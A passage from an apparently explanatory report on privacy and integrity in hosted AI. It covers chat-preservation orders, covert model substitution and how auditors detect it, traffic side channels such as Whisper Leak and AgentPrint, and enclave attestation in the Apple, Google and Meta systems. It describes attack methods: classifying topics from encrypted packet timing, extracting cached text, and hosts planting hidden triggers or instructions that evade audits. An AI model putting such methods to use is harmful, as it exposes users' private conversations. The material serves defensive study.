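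According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as business API customers without a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. Zero-retention customers were also exempt, because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers from them to preserve.

Suppose someone planned the dinner in ChatGPT Plus and deleted the chat on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it within 30 days, but the order required the company to keep it. The general duty ended on 26 September under an agreement described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to preserve the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In October the company said that only a small,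 audited legal and security team could access the preserved data, and that it would not hand the data over "at this time".

National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026, however, the court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million other, de-identified ChatGPT logs. De-identification helps less with an agent's transcripts than with short questions. Even with every name removed, a conversation about six diners, a Szechuan peppercorn allergy and an affair could identify Mike to anyone who knows the group.

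### When the model is not the one on the bill

A provider can also tamper with the service, and the user has few ways to notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies providers that advertise one model and run another, for example a version with 8 billion parameters instead of one with 70 billion. A provider would usually do this to save money, but could also do it by accident. An auditor who sees only the replies has to detect the swap even if the provider tries to evade detection, and has to avoid accusing honest providers.

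The task gets harder when the provider swaps only some of the replies. Let $P_{spec}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the advertised model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{alt}(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the substitute. If the provider sends a random fraction $\rho$ of requests to the substitute, the customer receives replies from the mixture

$$P_{actual}(y \mid x) = (1-\rho)\,P_{spec}(y \mid x) + \rho\,P_{alt}(y \mid x).$$

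Subtracting $P_{spec}$ from both sides leaves $\rho\,(P_{alt} - P_{spec})$. At $\rho = 0.1$, the visible difference is a tenth of what it would be after a complete swap. A test that compares averages then needs roughly a hundred times as many replies, because the required sample size scales with the inverse square of the difference.

Honest providers also use different sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how random the replies are), repetition penalties and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that a test that tolerates all these legitimate settings can have no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. A stricter test risks flagging an honest host for running the model at a different temperature.

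*API-TAIL* looks for odd individual replies instead of a shift in the average. A legitimate setting changes how likely the whole batch of replies is under the advertised model, while a substitute model produces some replies that remain unlikely at any temperature. The researchers tested this on 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and six substitute models. The honest services ran either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and the researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. Both models are open-weight, so outsiders can calculate how likely each reply was, which they can't fully do for Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models.

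*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also reports that audits based on a model's behaviour or style often fail against realistic substitutions, and that many stronger techniques need access that hosted services don't give. Customers usually see a fixed interface and have to investigate afterwards, with no control over the sampling or the internal logs. The paper proposes using the reasoning summaries that some services show, but these also come from the provider being audited.

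If a provider sends a random tenth of requests to a weaker model, a dinner agent that takes twenty steps has an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of using the weaker model at least once. Weaker models tend to be more vulnerable to prompt injection, so the swap would be most dangerous at the step where the agent reads a stranger's email.

Targeted changes are even harder to find. If a host planted a hidden trigger like those in the Android experiments, an auditor who never set it off would see normal replies. A host could also add a hidden instruction to favour one restaurant. Since tests have to allow for hosts' default instructions, a subtle addition might well pass as legitimate. TLS doesn't help because it protects the text only as far as the host, which is making the change.

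### What the size and timing of a reply reveal

Some leaks need no access to the text at all. TLS hides the content of a message but hardly changes its length. For the ciphers in common use,

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. That would reveal little if the whole reply arrived in one piece. But most services stream the reply as the model generates it, one or a few tokens at a time, so anyone who can watch the connection sees a long sequence of sizes and pauses. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi.

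In 2024 Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky showed that packet sizes revealed the length of each token, which narrowed down what the sentence could be. They reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare responded by adding a random-length string to each streamed token, as the researchers had recommended.

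Sending several tokens together also hides their individual lengths, but the pattern of packet sizes and timings can still reveal a reply's topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested this on 28 models from major providers. They chose one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded only the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timings, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

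Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Scores were lowest for Amazon's Nova models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5, at 71% to 78%, followed by Google's Gemini models at 82% to 84%.

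A government watching a whole network would find this harder, because very few conversations would be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a mix of 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms.

That projection goes beyond what the data can establish. If the classifier has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of unrelated conversations, its precision at this ratio is

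$$\frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}.$$

The experiment had at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model. Even if the researchers had tested the classifier on all of them, one false alarm would have cut the precision at 20% recall from 100% to about 19%. The 100% figures therefore mean that the researchers saw no false alarms in a sample too small to rule out a damaging rate. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. However, they tested only single questions and expect longer conversations to leak more. An agent produces many related replies in a row.

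They tried three defences, and the table gives results for GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked poorly.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random-length padding to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | A less smooth stream |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

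In simulations, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models. The paper also concludes that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, even though the score remains high. This is plausible because, by the formula above, a small rise in false alarms ruins the search for rare conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. All the published scores predate the fixes.

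### Leaks from shared caches and guessed words

The prompt cache creates a different leak, to other customers. If a new prompt begins with text that the server has recently processed, the server can reuse the earlier work and answer sooner. Some services also reuse work for prompts that are only similar in meaning. In a 2024 study that McDonald and Bar Or describe, Xinyao Zheng and colleagues showed that a customer on the same server could use differences in response time to infer what other customers had written. That customer needs only an account and a place on the shared server, and doesn't have to see anyone else's network traffic.

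The fix is to stop customers from sharing a cache, which means recomputing text that several of them have in common. Google says it ties each cache to one customer's project and never uses it to serve another. But if a company puts all its employees' agents in a single project, one employee's requests may still affect how quickly another's are answered. Turning caching off removes the signal but makes a long agent session slower and more expensive.

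Speculative decoding also saves time. A fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps the correct ones. Predictable text therefore arrives in larger bursts than surprising text. The pattern of bursts depends on the content, and someone watching the encrypted connection can measure it.

Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* relays the findings of an experiment with 50 prompts and four speculative decoding methods, run on research prototypes and on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. At a low temperature, an observer could tell which of the 50 prompts a user had sent in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes replies more varied, the range was 24% to 99.6%. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The higher temperature barely reduced the observer's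 accuracy against REST, one of the four methods.

These results show that an observer can recognise a prompt from a short known list, which is much easier than reading an unknown one. The researchers also found a more direct leak. Some speculative methods take their guesses from a store of existing text, and an attacker could extract confidential contents of that store at more than 25 tokens a second. A company that filled such a store with internal documents to speed up its agent would risk exposing them. The researchers propose padding the packets and combining tokens from several rounds before sending them, which is similar to the Whisper Leak defences.

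### Recognising an agent by its pauses

An agent's traffic has more structure than a chatbot's. A web search produces one burst of traffic while the agent retrieves pages and another while it summarises them. Image generation starts with a short text, then a wait, then a large transfer. Ordinary conversation flows more evenly. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) starts from these patterns and presents AgentPrint, a system built to identify hosted agents from the encrypted traffic between them and their users.

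AgentPrint counts packets and bytes in short slices of time. It recognised five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. In a closed test, with no unfamiliar agents, it picked the right agent from a set of 50 with 86.7% accuracy. When the researchers added unfamiliar agents, the typical score, which combines precision and recall, fell slightly but stayed above 0.80.

A user's choice of agents can hint at their occupation, because a doctor and a programmer tend to use different ones. The AgentPrint study simulated 3,306 users from 551 occupations in which language models are especially useful, and sorted the occupations into 12 groups. The correct group was among AgentPrint's top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The figure fell to 58.9% across all 923 occupations in the data. For 49 real people the figure was 69.1%, but that test used their preferences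 among agents, so it is weaker evidence of what an eavesdropper could learn from months of real traffic.

Work from 2026 suggests that the patterns are robust. *Detecting Shadow AI*, a paper on finding agents that employees run without permission, cites a large benchmark in which traffic alone identified the underlying model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each model equal weight. In the same benchmark, a single agent's traffic also contained signs of its task. The way a program opens an encrypted connection can also show which software library it uses. An employer could use these methods to find an unapproved agent with access to company email, and an internet provider could use the same signals to profile its customers.

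### What changes in an enclave or on a laptop

Moving the model into an enclave addresses leaks that depend on reading the server's memory. It does little about leaks that depend on watching the server from outside, because the reply still crosses the network in pieces and the hardware doesn't hide how long each piece took. To hide this, the software in the enclave would have to pad and batch its replies, as ordinary services do. Enclave hardware also has its own side channels, which are mainly useful to someone who controls the machine.

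| Risk | Model in an enclave | Model on the user's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Provider stores the prompts | Depends on whether the enclave's software sends out readable logs | No model provider receives them |
| Court orders the provider to preserve chats | Reaches whatever the provider can store in readable form | Provider has no chats, though a court could still reach the laptop |
| Provider swaps the model | Attestation can expose an unapproved one | User chooses the file and can check its signature |
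| Size and timing of streamed replies | Still open without padding or batching | Removed, because the reply never crosses the network |
| Shared prompt cache | Still open if customers share a cache | Removed if nobody else uses the model |
| Speculative decoding | Still open | Removed for observers on the network |
| Traffic pattern of tool calls | Still open | Only partly removed |

The last row matters most for an agent. When the harness runs on the laptop and the model runs in the cloud, an observer on the home network sees each exchange with the model and each connection to a search engine or booking site. Running the model locally removes only the exchanges with the model, so the network operator can usually still see which booking site the agent contacted and when.

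## How an enclave proves what it is running

When the dinner agent's model runs on ordinary servers, the user has to trust the provider about who reads the messages and which model answers. Confidential inference runs the model inside enclaves, usually on both a processor and a graphics chip, and gives the user's device evidence to check before sending anything. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the procedure for a system that summarises private messages using AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips.

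### From start-up to the first message

If the harness on the user's laptop called a model in a system like Meta's, the sequence would run as follows.

1. When the confidential virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip creates a key to encrypt its memory. The hypervisor never receives this key and sees only scrambled data.
2. The security processor hashes the software that starts the virtual machine, including its firmware and the core of its operating system. This hash is the measurement. The measured software contains a hash of the files it loads next, and the checks continue in this way up to the program that runs the model.
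3. The laptop opens a connection and sends a nonce, a random value that it has never used before.
4. The enclave generates a new pair of keys for the connection and never releases the private one.
5. The security processor produces a report with the measurement, the firmware versions and hashes that cover the nonce and the public key. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret built into the chip.
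6. The enclave sends the laptop this report, the certificates for the signing key, and proof that its software appears in a transparency log.
7. The laptop checks everything. Only if every check passes does it send the guests' messages, encrypted so that only that enclave can read them.

The certificates form a chain. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the individual chip's key. The laptop's software already contains the root key, so a dishonest server cannot substitute its own. The chip's key also depends on its firmware versions, so a machine rolled back to old firmware cannot sign as if it were running the newer version.

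Meta's own servers still pass the messages along to the enclave, but they cannot read them, because the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.

### The client's check

The user's device, or client, should send data only if all of these conditions hold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Send} \iff{} & \text{Chain} \land \text{Signature} \land \text{Fresh} \land \text{Bound} \\
& \land \text{Settings} \land \text{Logged} \land \text{Current} \land \text{GPU}
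\end{aligned}
$$

| Condition | What must be true | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Valid certificates link the signing key to the chip maker's root key | Anyone can invent a key and sign a report for an enclave that does not exist |
| Signature | The signature matches the report | The operator can edit the measurement in a genuine report |
| Fresh | The report covers this client's nonce | Someone who stole an old session key can reuse the report that came with it |
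| Bound | The report covers the public key of this connection | The operator can show a real enclave's report while reading the messages on an ordinary server |
| Settings | The firmware is recent enough and debugging is off | The operator can use a known flaw, or watch the enclave through its debugging tools |
| Logged | Every measurement appears in the transparency log | A genuine enclave can run software written to copy the messages out |
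| Current | No measurement has expired or been revoked | The operator can go back to an approved version that later proved faulty |
| GPU | The graphics chip has passed its own attestation | The enclave can hand the messages to an unprotected chip |

The Bound condition guards against a relay. A dishonest operator could run one genuine enclave, forward the laptop's nonce to it and return its fresh, correctly signed report. Every other condition would hold, but the laptop's encrypted connection could end on a different machine, where the operator could read about Mike's affair. Including the connection's public key in the report prevents this, because the other machine doesn't have the matching private key.

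Researchers are still refining this link. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the report to a value that the server creates afresh for each TLS connection. If that public value is $Y$, the report carries

$$b = H(\text{Encode}(\text{server role}, \text{group}, Y)),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and the group is the mathematical setting that the two sides have agreed for their key exchange. The laptop computes the same hash from its own connection, and a report made for any other connection will not match. The enclave's software must also establish that $Y$ came from a connection inside the enclave, since anyone can see $Y$ on the network.

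*PRA-TLS* (2026) tests a related protocol with Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. In that model, an attacker could not succeed by replaying old evidence, forging it or relaying it from another machine. The result covers only the design, so an implementation could still contain mistakes.

Meta publishes a new list of revoked software every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours. An operator who withheld the newest list could keep a revoked version in use for up to a day.

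### What the transparency log adds

A measurement is only a string of digits, so the laptop needs a way to check which measurements to accept. If the provider simply supplied a list of accepted measurements, it could add a special version for one user without anyone else seeing it. With a transparency log, clients reject any software whose hash the provider has not published. The provider could still publish the hash of a malicious version, but the log works mainly as a deterrent because publishing leaves a permanent record that outsiders can question.

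That depends on everyone seeing the same log. Many public logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes that lets outsiders detect removed or altered entries. Meta uses a simpler append-only list. Cloudflare keeps the list and signs each entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it.

Someone also has to be able to examine the software behind each hash. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs, sometimes after a delay of about 90 days if the programs contain security fixes that another company has not yet announced. It also logs the model weights and system prompts but keeps their contents private. A phone can therefore confirm that the enclave is using a model Meta has logged, but outside researchers cannot examine that model for a hidden trigger.

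### From the processor to the graphics chip

The processor's enclave does not automatically cover the graphics chip, or GPU. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Much of this mode is closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025) had to work out how it operates partly by intercepting traffic between the software and the GPU.

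Each H100 has its own identity key, built in at the factory. When the chip starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports. Software in the confidential virtual machine checks five certificates leading back to NVIDIA and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether any has been revoked. It then compares the measurements in the chip's report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

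The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on encryption keys. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the operator can see. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it in its own protected memory. A firewall keeps the operator's software out of that memory and most of the chip's controls. When Gu and colleagues tried to read the control area from outside, only 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations returned a nonzero value, but they could not determine what some of these were for.

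The researchers also found that an operator controlling the host could see unencrypted details about some commands, and might be able to repeat or reorder those commands. The timing of large transfers could reveal their size. The contents of both remained encrypted. The researchers could not determine how well NVIDIA's closed software protected some other data, and they reported their findings to the company.

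The client rarely checks the GPU's report itself. Meta's virtual machine checks it during start-up and shuts down if the check fails. The log covers the start-up software, so a client that verifies the log entry can infer that the GPU passed. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) uses the same arrangement, in which the program that serves the model starts only after the GPU check succeeds. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) instead places the GPU's report inside the processor's report, so that one signature covers both.

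### What changed from Hopper to Blackwell

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over fast links called NVLink. These results derive from the user's messages, so someone who could tap the links might recover part of the conversation. The eight-GPU mode of NVIDIA's Hopper chips assigns all eight to one confidential virtual machine but sends data over these links unencrypted (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). NVIDIA left out the encryption to improve performance. Meta acknowledges the risk but notes that the links are very fast and that nobody yet sells equipment for tapping them.

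Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the links for groups of up to eight GPUs.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | The same, with a faster direct method planned |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs |
| Smallest multi-GPU unit | All eight GPUs in the server | Two GPUs on the B300 |
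| GPU memory | Firewalled but not encrypted | Sources disagree |

Two papers disagree on the last row. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell encrypts the GPU's memory, but its researchers had no access to a Blackwell chip in confidential mode. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang tested Blackwell and describe the memory as firewalled instead, but they base this on work by Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100. The difference would matter mainly against an attacker who can physically probe the chip package.

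On a Blackwell B300 server, several customers can use separate groups of GPUs connected to the same switches. A customer can verify the processor, the GPUs and their confidential mode. But Yin and Wang found that the customer cannot verify the program that divides up the switches or the routing tables that direct traffic between GPUs. The customer still has to trust the data-centre operator for those.

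NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* extends the protection further in the following generation, to a full rack of GPUs.

### Protecting the messages or protecting the model

"The model runs in an enclave" can mean that the user's messages are private, that the model's weights are safe from theft, or both. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, treats these as independent goals that need separate designs.

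The user's device checks the attestation and encrypts the user's messages so that only the enclave can read them. The model's owner also checks the attestation to protect the weights, which are stored encrypted. When the enclave starts, it sends its attestation and a temporary public key to a key management service, a system that protects encryption keys. If the attestation is valid, the service returns the key that decrypts the weights, encrypted with the enclave's temporary public key.

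A company can use an enclave to protect a model's weights and still leave users' messages exposed. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the service provider decrypts the user's messages before passing them to the enclave, so it can read everything the dinner agent sends. A user who wants privacy has to ask whether the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave or at the provider's servers outside it.

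The user still has an indirect interest in protecting the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model with no provider watching for misuse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a recommendation from the research organisation RAND to use confidential computing, when available, for models with dangerous capabilities. RAND also wants the key that encrypts such a model's weights to be created and kept inside an enclave.

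The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key management service runs. If it runs in an ordinary cloud account, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login could change its rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. A service that runs inside an enclave avoids that weakness but is harder to build. The owner must also block enclave versions found to have flaws from getting the key. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version, wait for it to receive the key and then exploit the flaw.

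The user and the owner both have reason to care who wrote and compiled the enclave's software, because it could leak the user's messages or the owner's weights. If the source code is published, both can inspect it, but whoever compiles it could add something first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same program each time, so anyone can compile the published source and compare the result with the program in the enclave. Where a build isn't reproducible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source.

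### How much speed it costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models on a server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test with confidential mode on and off, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how much throughput (tokens generated per second) the models lost with confidential mode on.

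| Model | Parameters | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | One GPU, patched software, 1–32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 billion | One GPU, 16–64 requests | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | One GPU, unpatched software, 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | Four GPUs, 32 requests, 2,048-token replies | 1.5% |
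| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | Eight GPUs, 32 requests, 2,048-token replies | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | Eight GPUs, 32 requests, 256-token replies | 14.4% |

The GPUs calculate almost as fast in confidential mode. The delays come from moving data and handing out work. Each time the processor gives the GPU a task, encryption adds about 12 microseconds, so if generating one token for every active request takes $s$ separate tasks, the extra time is roughly

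$$\Delta t \approx s \times 12\ \mu\text{s}.$$

A test with a 9-billion-parameter model used about 185 tasks per step, which gives a calculated delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, enough to cut throughput by a third. Software that bundles many tasks together avoids most of this delay. Model-serving programs also normally copy finished tokens back to the processor while the GPU begins the next step. Confidential mode prevents that overlap unless developers change the software, which explains the large loss for Qwen3-8B.

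When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the links between them slows it further. Most of this slowdown occurs while the model reads the prompt, so a long reply spreads it over more tokens. This puts agents at a disadvantage, because they often read a long context only to produce a short tool call. When Asad and Grunseid limited MiniMax's replies to 256 tokens on four GPUs, the performance loss rose from 9% with a 4,000-token prompt to 14.5% with a 32,000-token one. But Qwen3.5-397B, divided among eight GPUs in a way that needs less communication, lost 11% with the shorter prompt and only 2% with the longer one. The MiniMax test ran without some optimisations that a working service would use, so its losses are probably higher than such a service would see.

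Other measurements give a similar range. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for Qwen3.5-397B on the newer B300. Yin and Wang, also using B300s, found losses from 1.1% for a lightly loaded service to 27.6% for a model that moves data often. Agents may also have to wait longer when a server moves a saved key-value cache back onto the GPU. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and changing one scheduling setting reduced it to 413.

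All three groups work for companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang ran each main test only once. Still, their results agree that a well-configured service can often lose only a few per cent of its performance, while standard software may lose a third. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes. NVIDIA says this is typically a one-time step at start-up, but a system like Meta's, which creates a new report for every connection, repeats part of the work.

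### Attestation identifies code

A correct report shows which software a genuine chip loaded, but it cannot show that the software is free of bugs. Auditors have to find those before the software runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how the enclave's program reads incoming data could let an attacker run code inside it. The launch measurement would stay the same, because the chip took it before the attack. Repeating the attestation helps only partly. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a system in which each machine renews its proof about every 72 minutes. This can reveal a change of hardware or settings but may miss an intruder who alters the running program only in memory.

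A client also learns little from attestation about how the model behaves. The client's check still passes even if the model has a hidden trigger or obeys text that a stranger planted in an email.

The procedure also depends on trusting the chip makers. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's encrypted service, excludes Cohere and the cloud provider from the parties that customers have to trust, but includes the processor, the GPU, their firmware and Intel's service for checking attestations. Customers can verify that service with an optional tool, but Intel also supplies the tool. Some of the firmware is closed, so attestation can show outsiders that it is the genuine version but not what it does. A manufacturer that built in a secret way to read memory could still issue valid certificates, and anyone who stole a genuine chip's signing key could forge reports for any software.

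## The private cloud systems of Apple, Google and Meta, and what auditors found

Apple, Google and Meta each run an enclave service for tasks that need more computing power than a phone has. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, and Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could summarise messages without Meta reading them. A dinner-planning agent on a phone could use such a service to run a large model that compares six people's calendars.

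All three companies promise that their staff cannot read what users send. The systems differ in who makes the chips, who keeps the records and how much outsiders can check.

| | Apple, original servers | Apple on Google Cloud | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own chips | Intel processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip | AMD processors, Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | AMD processors, NVIDIA H100 GPUs |
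| Who runs the machines | Apple | Google, under Apple's software | Google | Meta |
| What outsiders can inspect | All server programs and some source code | All server programs (promised) and open-source host software | At launch, only hashes of the programs | Programs, if Meta accepts the researcher |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| What hides the user's address | Another company's relay | The same | Relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly | Fastly's relay, though not for all traffic |
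| What remains after the reply | Nothing, by design | Nothing, by design | Nothing on disk, and data in memory only briefly | Nothing once the session ends |

### Apple's five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the service. Meta's white paper uses several of the same names, so the requirements help compare the systems.

1. **Stateless computation.** The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs.
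2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical limits have to uphold the promises, without relying on outside equipment such as the load balancers that distribute traffic.
3. **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's staff have no special way in, even during a serious outage.
4. **Non-targetability.** Nobody can go after one person's data without attacking the whole system, which would be easier to detect.
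5. **Verifiable transparency.** Outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run the same version.

Apple's original servers use its own chips and a cut-down operating system derived from iOS and macOS. Apple left out general-purpose logging and remote shells, which administrators normally use to log in to a machine. Only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the server. Each server encrypts its disk with keys that it discards at every restart, which makes leftover data unreadable.

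At the factory, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. The server then receives a certificate, and phones will not send data to a server without one.

Apple publishes each version of the server software within 90 days of logging it. It also offers a research environment that simulates one of the servers on a Mac. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple invited anyone to use these tools to test its privacy claims and offered rewards for finding flaws.

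### Moving into Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to the Google data centres that run Siri's agentic model. Until then, Apple had controlled the whole machine. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's original servers still run alongside Google's.

One of the two safeguards Apple added against compromised hardware is an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the fleet. Attestation can prove that a chip is genuine, but whoever holds the chip could still have tampered with it. The ledger makes it possible to check whether a machine belongs to the fleet.

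Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A root of trust is the hardware whose signature the rest of the attestation depends on. Someone who stole one vendor's signing key could not forge an attestation report without the other vendor's key. Apple does not name the pairs in its announcement, but Intel, NVIDIA and Google all supply security hardware for these machines.

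Apple also treats the hypervisor differently from most confidential computing, which assumes the operator's software is hostile and relies on the enclave to keep it out. Apple keeps that isolation but also includes the operator's software in the trusted computing base and requires it to be open to inspection. A larger trusted computing base is normally a weakness, but the inspection is meant to stop the host from being used for attacks that enclaves handle badly, such as side-channel attacks. Apple and Google developed open-source host software for this purpose, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

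Inside the enclave, a separate process first reads the network data, the step where malformed input is most likely to cause trouble. The encryption keys stay in another confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input, so an attacker who exploited a bug in the first process would still not have the keys.

Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, described a four-level scale for such systems at a conference that month. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarises it:

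| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly company policy |
| 1 | A sealed, auditable environment with measured start-up and tamper-resistant logging |
| 2 | Verifiable transparency, anonymous access and non-targetability |
| 3 | Defences against side channels and compromised hardware, with as little trust in the cloud operator as possible |

Apple wrote the scale, and its top level closely resembles what Apple says it has built. The scale is still useful for showing how much the phrase "runs in an enclave" leaves unspecified, since a system at level 1 could use much the same hardware as one at level 3.

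The Google servers did not yet have all of Apple's protections in June. Apple said they would gradually gain the rest during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ reported that an updated security guide would follow later in 2026. Apple also added a pop-up that month for features that send data to Google Cloud (Christoffel, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, 2026).

Apple published its list of security fixes for iOS 27 on 14 September, according to *Here’s every security fix included in iOS 27 and iPadOS 27* (Mendes, 2026). Apple does not appear to have publicly confirmed that the full set of protections is now in place. They may well be, but users cannot assume so from the June announcement, which is evidence of what Apple planned.

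### Google's chain of trust ends with Google

A phone that uses Meta's system checks the chip maker's signature itself. Google's system works less directly, as Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain in their review for the security company NCC Group:

1. The phone's software contains a public key and encrypts data so that only a server able to use the matching private key can read it.
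2. That private key stays in Keystore, a Google service that holds keys and uses them for other servers.
3. Keystore performs the decryption only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the service that manages tasks across Google's network.
4. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

The phone therefore relies on Google's own services to check the hardware. If Google as a whole decided to read users' data, it could have Borg Prime approve an altered server. Google also designs the TPUs that run the model, so users have to trust it as the chip maker too.

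Anderson and colleagues regard this as unavoidable for now, because the chip that runs the model has to work on readable data. In theory, a provider could compute on encrypted data or split the work among several companies so that no company saw all of it. Those methods work for simple jobs such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

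Google's Private AI Compute aims to protect user data from a rogue administrator, even one with hypervisor-level access to any number of servers. This protection is valuable but weaker than Google's marketing suggests. eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* quotes the company's promise of the "same security and privacy assurances you expect from on-device processing", but when a model runs on the phone, Google doesn't receive the data at all.

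Apple's original servers also concentrate trust in one company, since Apple makes the chips, writes the software and keeps the log. Its move to Google Cloud adds companies that could make mistakes, but makes it harder for any one of them to cheat alone. Meta buys its chips from AMD and NVIDIA, and its threat model does not cover collusion with them.

The bigger difference between Apple and Google at launch was how much outsiders could see. Google published hashes of its server programs before using them, but an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to check them properly. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* calls the launch version a foundation and promises deeper independent verification over time. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and the programs behind it, and to extend its bug rewards to the service. Pixel users could already see in a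 network log when their phone had used the service.

### What Meta keeps and what leaves the enclave

Meta's enclaves have no database of conversations, so when a WhatsApp user asks a follow-up question, the phone sends the earlier conversation again. Meta also turns off the persistent key-value cache, so work saved from one person's request cannot affect the speed of another's.

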